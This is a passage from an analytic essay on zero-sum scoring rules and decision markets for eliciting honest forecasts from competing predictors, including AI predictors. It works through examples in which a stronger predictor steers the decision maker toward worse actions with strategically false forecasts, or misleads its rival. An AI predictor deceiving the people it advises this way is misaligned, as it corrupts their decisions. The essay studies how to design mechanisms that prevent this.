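The harm can be much larger than ten percentage points. With the same two-way detail, the stronger predictor would still gain from overstating action B's chance of success as 0.6 if the true chance were only 0.06. The lie would lower its expected score by 0.665 nats, less than its advantage of 0.693. If there were three equally likely depots instead of two, the advantage would rise to ln 3, or 1.099 nats. The stronger predictor would then gain from steering even if action B were certain to fail and the weaker predictor said so. The stronger predictor would score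 ln 0.4 = −0.916 and the weaker −1.099, a difference of 0.182.

The decision maker can fix this by asking only about success, not about the depot. That works here because both predictors know the chances of success. It is harder when people can't say in advance everything that matters to them. If they ask for detailed forecasts to avoid missing something important, they also give the stronger predictor more questions on which it could have an advantage.

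### Markets that reward improvements on the last price

Some prediction markets pay traders in almost the same way. The market opens with a public forecast, which acts as its price. Any trader can replace the current forecast with a new one and later receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The old forecast corresponds to the weaker predictor's forecast.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. A *decision market* is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action. Once trading ends, the decision maker uses the final prices to choose an action, and the organiser cancels the markets for the other actions.

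*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who uses a decision market to choose which of two developers to hire. The market gives the first developer a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second 80%. A trader believes the first developer's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about the second. If the trader reports honestly, the manager hires the second developer and the trader earns nothing, because the price for that developer was already right. If the trader instead raises the first price to 70% and lowers the second below 70%, the manager hires the first developer, and the trader expects a Brier payment of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, or about 0.022 nats under the log score.

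*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a trader profits by steering a company into an investment that the trader correctly believes is bad. The company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader to act agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the trader honestly corrects solar's price, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader corrects solar's price but also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9, which is the squared distance between the old price and the trader's belief, summed over profit and loss without halving.

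No scoring rule gives traders in a decision market an incentive to forecast honestly if the decision maker takes the action with the best final forecast. Chen and colleagues credit this general result to Othman and Sandholm. It holds even for *myopic* traders, who consider only the payment for their current forecast and don't plan to mislead others and profit later.

The result goes further than the impossibility theorem for a single predictor. Asymmetric payments can avoid that theorem, but in a market the subtraction undoes their effect. Suppose the decision maker adds a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier score. A lone honest expert then expects *q*², where *q* is the chosen action's chance of success, and so wants the action most likely to succeed. In a market, the old and new forecasts for the same action both earn the bonus, so it cancels and the trader is paid only for reducing the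 squared error. In the hiring example, a lone expert with this bonus would expect 0.64 from the second developer and 0.49 from the first, while a trader would still expect zero from the second and 0.01 from the first.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to any decision rule that can leave some action with no chance of being taken.

These markets differ from a zero-sum contest between two predictors in three ways. First, an old price is fixed, whereas a weaker predictor can adjust its reports if it expects the stronger one to steer. Second, the traders' payments add up to the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's, rather than to zero, and the organiser pays the difference. Third, the decision maker in these examples sees only the last price, so a trader can make a good action look bad at no cost.

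That last difference would matter in the hiring example. If the manager used the optimistic-max rule and still considered the old 80% forecast for the second developer, the trader would have to overstate the first developer's chance as more than 80%. That overstatement would be larger than the old price's ten-point error, so the trader would lose by making it. The depot example still works under the optimistic-max rule because the advantage there is much larger than the loss from lying.

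### Predictable advantages and luck

An accuracy advantage is a difference in expected scores, so it can affect a predictor's reports only if the predictor knows beforehand which actions it has the advantage on. Suppose the weaker predictor's forecast is off by 0.2 on one of ten actions and right about the others. If the stronger predictor doesn't know which action that is, its expected Brier advantage is 0.004 on each of the ten, and it has no reason to prefer one to another. If it does know, its advantage is 0.04 on that action and zero on the rest, so it gains by overstating that action by any amount less than 0.2.

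The winner of a particular contest may have had no such advantage. MacKay distinguishes a forecaster's *penalty* from its *exposure*. The penalty is the expected loss from reporting something other than the truth, and the exposure is how far the outcome moves the score up or down. In the short run, exposure affects the score more than the penalty does. MacKay won a department forecasting contest for the 2010 football World Cup with an average Brier score of −0.298 over 64 matches, 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' probabilities. MacKay suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a lead of more than about 0.02 would have shown real skill, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

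A decision maker would therefore struggle to tell from past scores that one predictor is better, or that it is lying. MacKay gives the example of a forecast of 0.6 for events whose true chance is 0.5, an error the same size as the lie about action B. The expected penalty is 0.01 per forecast, but the score on a single event typically varies by 0.1. The false forecast has about a 16% chance of beating the true one over 100 events, and about a 2% chance over 400. The stronger predictor doesn't need past scores to tell that it is better if it knows the source of its advantage, such as data that its rival lacks.

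Average scores can also hide a large advantage on a single action. If users chose evenly among a thousand films, a Brier advantage of 0.36 on *Pulp Fiction* would change the average difference between the two predictors by only 0.00036. The predictors could therefore look equally good on any realistic test, and the difference would show up in the average only after the stronger one had started steering users toward that film. The average could then make a predictor with one special advantage look better on films in general.

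A predictor may also think it has an advantage when it doesn't. If it treats its own beliefs as the truth, it will count every disagreement as its rival's mistake, so two equally accurate predictors could each have reason to steer the decision maker toward the actions on which they disagree most. A predictor that treats disagreement as evidence that it may be wrong will expect a smaller advantage and so have less reason to steer.

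## Whether the weaker predictor can cancel the steering

The weaker predictor loses whatever the stronger one gains by steering, so it has a reason to push the decision maker the other way, and the two efforts might cancel. Hudson and Treutlein noted this in their 2023 proposal, but warned that the gap in ability or some feature of the decision procedure could keep the efforts from canceling. The outcome depends heavily on whether the weaker predictor knows it is weaker.

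### A weaker predictor that trusts its own forecasts

In the depot example, both predictors correctly give action A a 0.6 chance of success and action B a 0.5 chance, and they differ only about the depot under action B. Suppose now that the weaker predictor is wrong about the depot rather than just ignorant. It gives the north depot a 90% chance, while the stronger predictor correctly treats each depot as equally likely.

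If the decision maker takes action B and both predictors report what they believe, the stronger one expects to win 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats. The weaker one, using its own probabilities, also expects to win, by 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats.

Both predictors prefer action B, so the weaker one has no reason to defend action A and does not cancel the steering. Under the optimistic-max rule, one of them has to report a chance of success just above 0.6 for action B, with an expected loss of 0.020 nats. Each would rather the other made this report, but either would make it if necessary.

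In the film example, too, the weaker predictor would favor the steering if it believed its own forecast of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. It would expect to win 0.504 under the Brier score when the stronger predictor steers the user toward that film, but it actually loses 0.348 on average.

A predictor can know its own limits and still not resist the steering. In the original depot example, the weaker predictor knows that it is guessing. If it assumes that its rival is guessing too, it expects no loss from action B and so has no reason to prevent it.

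### A weaker predictor that knows it is behind

Suppose the stronger predictor is certain of the depot and the weaker one knows this. If the weaker predictor reports honestly, the stronger one steers the decision maker and the weaker one loses 0.673 nats. The weaker predictor can respond by making action A look better. Making action B look worse wouldn't help, because the optimistic-max rule ignores the less favourable report.

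A small exaggeration by the weaker predictor doesn't cancel the steering, because the stronger predictor can respond by raising its forecast for action B. It then gains its advantage of 0.693 nats minus the penalty for its own exaggeration. If it lets the decision maker take action A instead, it reports the true 0.6 and gains the weaker predictor's penalty for exaggerating.

| Weaker predictor's report for A | Stronger's payment if it outbids with B (nats) | Stronger's payment if it lets A stand (nats) |
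|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.606 | 0.023 |
| 0.80 | 0.470 | 0.105 |
| 0.88 | 0.262 | 0.252 |
| 0.90 | 0.182 | 0.311 |

The two payments become equal, at about 0.256 nats, when the weaker predictor reports just over 0.88. This gives an equilibrium with the following chances of success:

| | Truth | Stronger predictor's report | Weaker predictor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
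| Action B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Suppose the decision maker breaks ties in favour of action A. The stronger predictor could raise its report for action B so that the decision maker chooses B, but it would score slightly less than it does now. The weaker predictor could lower its report for action A, but the decision maker would then choose action B and the weaker predictor would still lose 0.256 nats. So neither predictor gains by changing its reports.

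The decision maker takes the right action here, but based on a forecast of 0.88 when the true value is 0.60. Hudson's theorem guarantees both the right choice and an honest forecast of the chosen action. In this case the forecast is not honest, and the choice is right only because of how the decision maker breaks the tie. If the decision maker breaks ties in favour of action B, the same reports are still an equilibrium with the same payments, but the decision maker takes the worse action.

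The Brier score leads to the same kind of standoff at a report of about 0.79. The weaker predictor then loses 0.038, compared with the 0.115 it would lose by reporting honestly.

The weaker predictor loses less by blocking when the stronger predictor is promoting a very bad action. In the version with three depots and an action B that is certain to fail, the weaker predictor only has to report 0.66 for action A. It loses about 0.009 nats by doing this, compared with 0.182 if it is honest. The worse action B is, the more the stronger predictor loses by exaggerating it, and the sooner it stops. The weaker predictor therefore loses the most by blocking when the two actions are nearly as good as each other, which is also when blocking is least needed.

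This defense requires the weaker predictor to know which action it is outmatched on and roughly by how much. If it reports 0.80 for action A, the stronger predictor makes a higher report and the weaker one loses 0.470. If it reports 0.90, it prevents action B from being chosen but takes a penalty of 0.311. If its rival has no advantage, it takes the whole penalty for no benefit.

The weaker predictor must also be able to influence the decision. Over many contests, the stronger predictor would build a better record, and a decision maker might sensibly start ignoring the weaker one. The weaker predictor would then have no effect on the decision, however much it exaggerated.

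### When each predictor knows something the other doesn't

In these examples one predictor knows everything the other does, and more. More commonly, each probably has some *private information*, meaning something relevant to the outcome that the other doesn't know. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule to keep such predictors honest, and ran into a further obstacle. Only the forecast for the chosen action counts, so a predictor does best by reporting what it would believe about an action if it learned that the decision maker had chosen it. That choice would be evidence of what the other predictor reported.

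Suppose a company's usual supplier has a 0.6 chance of delivering on time. A new supplier has two factories, each equally likely to be good or bad. The new supplier's chance of delivering on time is 0.8 if both are good, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.2 if neither is. Each predictor has inspected a different factory. A predictor gives the new supplier a 0.65 chance if the factory it inspected is good, and a 0.35 chance if that factory is bad.

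Suppose the first predictor found a bad factory and its rival reports honestly. If the first predictor is also honest, the company will choose the new supplier only when the rival reports 0.65, which means that the other factory is good. So whenever the first predictor's forecast is scored, the true chance is 0.5. Although the predictor believes the chance is 0.35 when it reports, reporting 0.5 improves its expected Brier score by 0.0225 in those cases and doesn't affect the choice.

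This can discourage a predictor with good news from sharing it. Suppose both predictors report 0.50 after finding a bad factory and 0.60 after finding a good one, and the company stays with its usual supplier in a tie. Then the company never switches, and both predictors earn zero.

A predictor with good news could get the new supplier chosen by reporting its true belief of 0.65. If the rival also has good news, the truth is 0.8 and the honest predictor wins 0.0175, because 0.65 is closer to the truth than the rival's 0.60. If the rival has bad news, the rival's 0.50 is exactly right and the honest predictor loses 0.0225. The two cases are equally likely, so the honest predictor loses 0.0025 on average.

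These reports are an equilibrium because a predictor with bad news would lose even more by promoting the new supplier. The company stays with its usual supplier even when both factories are good, accepting a 0.6 chance instead of a 0.8 chance. Each predictor is avoiding a comparison it expects to lose, rather than trying to steer the company toward one supplier.

### Is there a rule that solves the problem?

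In a 2024 progress report on the funding site Manifund, Hudson wrote that the project had achieved every result it hoped for except one on private information. Hudson had worked on that problem extensively and thought a solution was unlikely to exist without further, unrealistic assumptions. Hudson also wrote that year that a solution would probably be a proof that the existing zero-sum rule is sufficient, rather than a more complicated rule.

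Such a proof can't cover every case, because the depot example is a counterexample. It would have to assume a limit on how far apart the predictors can be. With two outcomes and the Brier score, for instance, steering could lower the chance of success by at most 0.05 if the weaker predictor was honest, right about the best action and never off by more than 0.05 on the other actions.

This limit holds only when there are few outcomes to predict. In the depot example, the stronger predictor could gain under the Brier score by promoting an action with a true chance of 0.2 over one with a chance of 0.6, even though its rival knew both numbers.

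In their latest work, Hudson and colleagues assume that both predictors have the same beliefs, so they don't address private information. In their experiments, one model plays every expert. Their method does suggest a way to deal with irrelevant details, because the predictors choose which outcomes to distinguish and are rewarded for keeping the list short. A predictor can challenge the list by proposing finer distinctions, and gains if these change the decision. With shared beliefs, the predictors would leave out the depot, which has no bearing on the right choice, but the proofs don't cover a predictor that would benefit from keeping it in.

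Some related problems do have impossibility results. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. One of them is better informed, and the public sees only the results of the government's decisions. Each wants the public to conclude that it is the better informed one, so the contest is zero-sum.

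If the government and the opposition choose at the same time, the public can identify the better-informed side in the long run by adding up a suitable score. In one such score, for two actions, the government gains the benefit of its action if the opposition recommended the same one, and loses that amount if it didn't. Suppose everybody knows that one action brings a benefit of 9 and the other a benefit of 1. If the government always took the better action, the opposition would recommend the other, and the government would lose 9 points each time. In equilibrium, the government takes the better action only one time in ten.

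Babichenko proves that, with two actions, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Choosing at random already guarantees half. The theorem is about people who choose actions, not predictors who report probabilities, so it doesn't settle Hudson's question. But it makes Hudson's pessimism more plausible, because it shows that rewarding people for looking better informed can badly distort decisions even when the reward goes to the person who is better informed.

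A decision maker who is willing to choose partly at random also has reason for optimism. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, design a procedure for groups whose members have private information, preferences, and a vote on what to do. They borrow a technique from Chen and colleagues' work on decision markets to stop members from voting for whichever option would pay them best as forecasters. The procedure gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the forecasting payment by that chance.

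This technique would remove the incentive to steer in the depot example. If the decision maker takes action B one time in ten, the stronger predictor wins 6.93 nats each time, or 0.693 on average. If the decision maker takes it nine times in ten, the average is still 0.693. The technique also deals with the obstacle in the supplier example, because the larger scores for rare choices exactly offset their rarity. A predictor that found a bad factory would again do best by reporting 0.35.

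Private information therefore doesn't rule out honest forecasts in general. Hudson's difficulty comes from combining it with a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best. Giving up that rule may be acceptable when choosing a supplier, but not when a bad choice could be catastrophic.

### Letting the predictors talk first

Hudson conjectured that predictors with private information might be able to pool it by repeatedly making public predictions before the decision. If they had the same prior beliefs, some combination of scoring rule and decision rule would lead them to the beliefs they would hold if each had all the others' information. They would then know the same things, as the original theorem requires.

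The conjecture resembles Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior and their current beliefs are common knowledge between them, those beliefs must be the same. In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved a related result about markets in which traders repeatedly revise a price. For a broad class of securities, the traders' private information ends up in the price even though they act strategically. But no decision depends on the price in Ostrovsky's markets, so traders can't influence a decision by changing it.

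Predictors can also agree without pooling their information. Suppose the new supplier delivers on time if its two factories use the same software, and late otherwise. Each factory uses one of two equally likely programs, and each predictor knows the program at a different factory. Each predictor alone gives the supplier a 0.5 chance of delivering on time. They could exchange that number forever without learning whether the supplier will be on time, though they could work it out by sharing which program each factory uses.

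*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results showing that honest agreement does lead to accuracy when the two sides' information is *substitutable*. Roughly, this means that learning one side's information makes the other's less useful, as when both have noisy readings of the same thing. The known guarantees are very weak, though. With two actions, they require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure, with 95% probability, that the estimate of each action's value is within 0.1 of the best possible estimate, although real conversations may need far fewer.

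A predictor in a zero-sum contest also has an incentive to be dishonest in the early rounds. Hudson acknowledged that it might mislead its rival then to cause larger mistakes later. If the stronger predictor in the depot example names the north depot in the first round, its rival can copy the answer and the advantage disappears. If it withholds the answer, it keeps its advantage of 0.693 nats. If it could get its rival to assign the south depot a 90% probability, its advantage would rise to 2.303 nats. A rival cautious enough to disregard the claim would also learn nothing from the conversation.

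### Competing advisers with goals of their own

Collina and colleagues' main result is more encouraging, and concerns AI advisers whose objectives depend on what the user does. Suppose two drug companies each build an AI system to advise doctors. Each system's objective is the patient's health, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. Neither objective exactly matches the doctor's, but their average is the patient's health plus 0.1 whichever of the two drugs the doctor prescribes. The 0.1 doesn't affect the choice between the drugs, so the two biases cancel.

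In general, Collina and colleagues require some weighted average of the advisers' utilities to match the user's utility for every action and every state of the world, up to a constant and an error of at most ε. The set of all weighted averages of the advisers' utilities is their *convex hull*. Each adviser commits to a way of answering, and the user, knowing these commitments, makes the best use of the answers.

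The theorem shows that if a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that adviser.

If one adviser switched to giving the advice that is best for the user, the user would follow it, and the result would be the same whichever adviser had switched. In equilibrium no adviser wants to switch, so each likes the current result at least as much as the one that is best for the user. Some weighted average of the advisers' utilities is within ε of the user's utility, so the user must also do about as well in the current result as in the best one.

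This theorem doesn't solve the problem of unequal predictors, partly because it assumes that all the advisers have the same information. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), lets each adviser have different information. The guarantee then falls to what a perfectly aligned adviser could achieve using only the information that all the advisers have. In the supplier example, the predictors have no inspection result in common, so the guarantee would be the usual supplier's 0.6 chance. With both results, the company could average 0.65 by switching whenever both factories were good.

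In the depot example, both predictors know the chances of success, and that common information would be enough for an aligned adviser to recommend action A. The difficulty is that predictors concerned only with relative accuracy don't meet the convex-hull condition.

The condition doesn't strictly apply to these advisers, because their payments depend on their reports as well as on the action and the outcome. But if both report honestly, the stronger predictor wins 0 under action A and 0.693 nats under action B, whether or not the action succeeds, and the weaker one loses the same amount. Every weighted average of their payments is therefore the same for success as for failure. If the user values success at 1 and failure at 0, the average must be off by at least 0.5 for one of the two outcomes. So ε is at least 0.5, and subtracting 2ε removes at least 1, which leaves no guarantee.

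In the drug example, only the advisers' biases are zero-sum, so averaging cancels them and leaves the advisers' shared interest in the patient. In Hudson's contest, the entire payment is zero-sum, so averaging with equal weights leaves nothing. Averaging with unequal weights leaves only some multiple of one predictor's lead in accuracy.

To test how easily a group of AI systems can meet their condition, Collina and colleagues had 100 versions of a model rate films and judge moral scenarios. The best weighted average of the versions had about half the squared error of the best single version on the moral scenarios, and less than a third of it on the films. This supports the condition for advisers whose values differ from the user's in many directions, but it isn't evidence about predictors whose only goal is to beat each other.

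Competition can sometimes drive fully zero-sum advisers to reveal everything. Collina and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Ravindran and Cui that shows this for advisers with exactly opposed preferences over what the user believes. But in the standard setting, the result requires the user to have a different best action for every state of the world, so it doesn't cover a user with two actions and four possible states.

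The decision maker could give the predictors a shared interest in success by adding a bonus for it to both their scores. In the depot example, steering lowers the chance of success by 0.1 and raises the stronger predictor's score by 0.673 nats, so the bonus would have to exceed 6.73 nats to stop it. The decision maker would also have to assign a numerical value to success, which Hudson's symmetric scores were designed to avoid.

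## How the decision procedure widens or narrows the room for steering

The stronger predictor's gain from steering depends on how the decision maker turns reports into a choice. Hudson proves guarantees for several decision rules when all predictors have the same information, and the depot example shows how each rule performs when one predictor knows more. In that example, A is the better action, with a 0.6 chance of success against 0.5 for B, but the stronger predictor has an advantage of 0.693 nats on B because only it knows the depot.

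The table shows what the stronger predictor does under four rules if the weaker one is honest. The numbers in the second column are reported chances of success.

| Decision rule | Stronger predictor's best reports | How often the decision maker takes B | Stronger predictor's expected payment (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-max | Just above 0.6 for B | Always | 0.673 |
| Mean-max | Just below 0.4 for A | Always | 0.693 |
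| Random-max | About 0.55 for both, with B slightly ahead | Half the time | 0.34 |
| Disagreement-seeking | The truth | Always | 0.693 |

### Rules for combining the reports

Under the optimistic-max rule, talking A down has no effect, so the stronger predictor has to talk B up and loses 0.020 nats by doing so. The rule can be hard to stick to, because a sensible person may not want to ignore the more pessimistic adviser when the two disagree sharply about an action. Hudson therefore also analyses the *mean-max rule*, under which the decision maker averages the reports on each action and takes the action with the best average. With two equally informed predictors, this rule is also quasi-strictly proper if the decision maker's preferences satisfy Independence. This condition requires that someone who prefers one outcome distribution to another still prefers it after mixing both with the same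 third distribution. Anyone who maximises an average value, like the firm choosing its software, meets it.

In the depot example, the stronger predictor can steer without penalty under mean-max. If it reports anything below 0.4 for A, the average for A falls below 0.5 and the decision maker takes B. The false forecast for A is then never tested, and the forecast for B can be honest, so the stronger predictor wins its full advantage. By reporting zero for A, it could lower A's average to 0.3 and get an action with a true chance of only 0.31 chosen, while forecasting that action honestly.

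The weaker predictor also has a harder time resisting. Under the optimistic-max rule it can block the steering by exaggerating A's chances, but here even claiming that A is certain to succeed produces only a tie if the stronger predictor reports zero for A. Understating B's chances is dangerous, because if the weaker predictor gives B a 0.05 chance of success, the stronger one can still get B chosen by reporting just over 0.55, and it then wins about 1.52 nats because its rival's forecast for B is so poor.

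Mean-max has a separate problem with more than two predictors, even when they all know the same things. Suppose one action has a 0.9 chance of success and another 0.8, and all three predictors report 0.2 for the better action and 0.8 for the worse one. No single predictor can correct this, because even if one reports 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse one, the averages are about 0.47 and 0.53, and the decision maker still takes the worse action. Two predictors acting together could correct it and would profit, which is why Hudson's theorem for larger groups assumes that predictors can coordinate.

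Under the *random-max rule*, the decision maker picks one predictor at random and takes the action that looks best according to its reports. Equally informed predictors favour the same action in equilibrium, so the draw makes no difference and the rule is quasi-strictly proper. In the depot example, the stronger predictor controls only half the decisions. When the draw picks the weaker one, the decision maker takes A and scores the stronger predictor's forecast for it. The stronger predictor does best by shifting both forecasts slightly, to about 0.55, which loses it 0.005 nats on average.

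The weaker predictor can't stop this, because the decision maker ignores its reports whenever the draw picks the stronger predictor. The weaker predictor also has no reason to exaggerate. The forecasts therefore stay fairly close to the truth, but the decision maker takes the worse action half the time.

Under random-max, the stronger predictor can also gain by promoting much worse actions. Suppose B is certain to fail. Under the optimistic-max rule, with two possible depots, the stronger predictor would lose by overstating B's chance of success as 0.6. Under random-max, it can report about 0.3 for both actions. It wins 0.336 nats when the draw picks it and loses 0.192 when the draw picks its rival, an average gain of 0.072. The decision maker's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

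Hudson combines the two ideas in a rule that almost always uses mean-max but occasionally leaves one predictor out of the average. When the predictors have equal knowledge, this small chance of exclusion is enough to make the rule work for groups of any size, but it does little against an advantage this large. If the decision maker leaves each predictor out 1% of the time, the stronger one can report 0.39 for A and still expect about 0.685 nats.

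All of these rules leave some room for lies about untaken actions. The *disagreement-seeking rule* removes that room by taking an action on which the reports differ, if there is one, and otherwise taking the action that looks best. With equally informed predictors, the only equilibrium is honesty about every action. But Hudson points out that this result relies heavily on all of them knowing the exact truth. If each forecast is off by even 0.001, the predictors disagree about everything and the choice has nothing to do with what the decision maker wants. Under optimistic-max or mean-max, the same small errors would at worst lead to a nearly optimal action.

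When the predictors have unequal knowledge, this rule leads the decision maker to the action that benefits the stronger one, even if both report honestly. Their reports agree about A and differ about the depot under B, so the decision maker takes B and the stronger predictor wins 0.693 nats.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues' technique of giving every action some chance, and dividing the score by that chance, works whatever the predictors know. Suppose the chance of taking action *a* is φ(*a*), and the stronger predictor's advantage on it is *d*(*a*). If both predictors are honest, the stronger one expects

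Σ φ(*a*) × *d*(*a*)/φ(*a*) = Σ *d*(*a*).

The chances cancel, so the stronger predictor's expected payment is the sum of its advantages on all the actions. It still wins the contest, but it can't increase that payment by changing the decision. Every forecast now counts in full, so any false one lowers its expected payment.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions carry proportionally more weight.

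The method also works for a single predictor, so Hudson's zero-sum scoring is attractive mainly to people who are unwilling to choose at random.

If the decision maker gives any action zero probability, the impossibility result for decision markets applies again. When two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take, both expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer its own honest report.

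The probabilities of taking each action can be very unequal. Taking A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time lowers the chance of success by only 0.001 compared with always taking A. The decision maker can also set these probabilities after reading the reports, because the predictors don't need to know them in advance. They only need to trust that none is zero and that the decision maker will divide the score by the probability of the action taken.

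Choosing an action at random does little harm when the worst option is a slightly less reliable delivery, but it is dangerous when one option is a disaster, because the decision maker has to carry out whatever action the draw selects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the manager who is hiring a developer. They write that committing to sometimes hire the slower one is "simply not credible", and that a more believable scheme is probably necessary before anyone uses these markets in practice. If predictors expect the decision maker to back out after an unlucky draw, they have no reason to be honest about the actions the decision maker would refuse to take.

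The decision maker also has to know the exact probability with which it takes each action. Suppose it divides the score for action B by 0.1 but unknowingly takes B with probability 0.2 when the forecasts make B look attractive. The stronger predictor can then double its expected score on B from 0.693 to about 1.386 nats, minus whatever it loses by forecasting falsely. The probabilities are easy to get right when a computer draws the action, but Hudson doubts that people deciding for themselves could state theirs.

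Rarely chosen actions also produce very large rewards. If B has a 1% chance, the decision maker multiplies B's score by 100, and the stronger predictor wins about 69 nats when the draw selects B and nothing otherwise. The chance that B is never selected in 100 decisions is 37%. An AI system learning from these rewards would need many decisions to learn anything about B, and Hudson notes that arbitrarily small chances require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

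A limited budget sets a minimum chance for every action, because a forecaster's payment is divided by the chance of the action being taken. Suppose the most a forecaster could earn on any action before this division is one dollar, and the decision maker can pay out at most 100 dollars. Then every action must have at least a 1% chance. With fifty actions, Chen and colleagues' best rule gives each action 1% and adds the remaining 50% to the favourite, so the decision maker takes the favourite only 51% of the time.

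*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shifts the risk of these payments from traders towards the organiser. Traders buy contracts on the outcomes and can lose only what they paid. In the paper's numerical example, a trader moves the forecast for one action from 0.5 to 0.88 and for another from 0.5 to 0.27. If the first action has a 1% chance of being chosen, the trader could lose about 143 dollars under Chen and colleagues' scheme but about 2 dollars under Wang and Pfeiffer's. The organiser's largest possible loss rises from about 57 dollars to 198, and because traders can buy any number of contracts, no deposit made in advance is sure to cover the organiser's losses.

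### Randomising only over acceptable actions

With equally informed predictors, a decision maker can randomise without risking a disaster. Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring and an optimistic rule, the decision maker can randomise only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. In equilibrium, it gets honest forecasts for all of those actions and chooses each with the same probability as it would with full information. The rule has to behave sensibly so that, for instance, an even worse report about an action already ruled out doesn't affect the probabilities of the others. The scores don't need to be divided by these probabilities, because equally informed honest predictors expect a score of zero from every action.

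This no longer works when one predictor has an advantage. Suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. In the depot example, the stronger predictor's expected score is 0.069 nats if it reports honestly and 0.606 nats if it reports just over 0.6 for B.

The decision maker could try dividing by the chances as well, but the predictors can influence which actions are on the list. Suppose it rules out any action whose best report is below 0.55 and gives the second-best remaining action a 1% chance. With honest reports, B is off the list and the stronger predictor earns nothing. If the stronger predictor reports 0.55 for B, it expects 0.688 nats, however small the chance of taking B. The decision maker loses little, since it takes B only 1% of the time. But with three possible depots, a predictor would gain by getting even an action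 that is certain to fail onto the list, so the list can't be relied on to exclude disastrous actions.

### Paying for results

A decision maker who doesn't want to randomise can instead give predictors a stake in the outcome. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the decision maker might sell an expert shares that pay 1 if the delivery succeeds, at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily with the number bought. An expert who believes the chance of success is 0.6 buys until the price reaches 0.6, which is 0.6 of a share at a total cost of 0.18. Its expected profit is 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18, compared with 0.125 under B, so it recommends A. The size of its purchase reveals its forecast.

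Nobody earns anything for naming the depot, so knowing the depot no longer gives an expert a reason to prefer B.

The scheme extends to several experts with different information if they have the same prior beliefs. Each reports what it knows and what it would recommend given each possible report from the others. In the earlier example of a new supplier with two factories, both experts would hold shares in on-time delivery. Each would then benefit if the company knew what it had found, and the company could switch suppliers exactly when both factories were good. Zero-sum scoring, by contrast, allowed an equilibrium in which the company never switched.

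Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the decision maker gives up some freedom in how it pays the experts. If the experts' information could point in any direction, no expert may profit when the project fails. That rules out zero-sum payments based on results, since whatever one expert lost from a failure, the other would gain. The decision maker also can't pay experts according to how much they changed its mind. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects a payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's stake beforehand, according to how valuable its information is likely to be.

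Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler arrangement in response to Hudson and Treutlein's 2023 proposal. One predictor recommends an action and receives a payment in proportion to how well things turn out. The other forecasts the action's consequences and earns an ordinary proper score. The forecaster can't steer the decision because it reports only after the recommendation, and the recommender has no accuracy score to improve. Both have a reason to be honest even if they know different things, and the decision maker gets a full forecast as well as a good recommendation.

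In the depot example, either predictor could take either job and the decision maker would choose A. The arrangement combines information less well. A recommender who has inspected only one of the supplier's factories switches whenever that factory is good, so the average chance of on-time delivery is 0.625, against 0.65 with both inspection results. The forecaster could share its result before the recommendation, but then it would again have reason to push the recommender towards whatever is easiest to predict.

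Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring has the advantage of not requiring the decision maker to specify its values. If people could write down exactly what they wanted, they could train an AI system to pursue it directly and would have less need for predictors.

Oesterheld answered that paying for results doesn't require this. The decision maker only has to judge the one outcome that happens, and can do so afterwards. Under zero-sum scoring it has to compare distributions over outcomes, most of which will never happen, and that may be much harder. Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the distributions than to let a stated set of values effectively make the choice. Oesterheld pointed out that a person can also look at the distributions when paying for results, and worried that predictors would search for actions whose distributions look good to people rather than actions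 that are good.

Oesterheld is right that nobody has to write down a complete list of values in advance. But a recommender's reward still depends on a number that someone assigns to the result. The more serious difficulty, which Hudson raises in a later paper, is that some outcomes change what the decision maker wants or its ability to report honestly what it thinks. A recommender rewarded according to a person's satisfaction would gain from an action that leaves the person satisfied for bad reasons. A predictor rewarded only for accuracy has no such stake, although one with an accuracy advantage may have other reasons to steer.

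Zero-sum scoring also works for some preferences where paying a single expert doesn't. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally deserving patients, and would rather toss a coin than choose either patient outright. Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can get a single expert to recommend the best action only if the decision maker never prefers a mixture of outcomes to every outcome in it. The hospital's preference violates this condition, but Hudson's theorem requires only that the hospital can say which of two distributions it prefers, and it can. Oesterheld granted that this is a real difference but didn't consider it very important, since most decision makers care about expected value.

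### Choosing which outcomes to score

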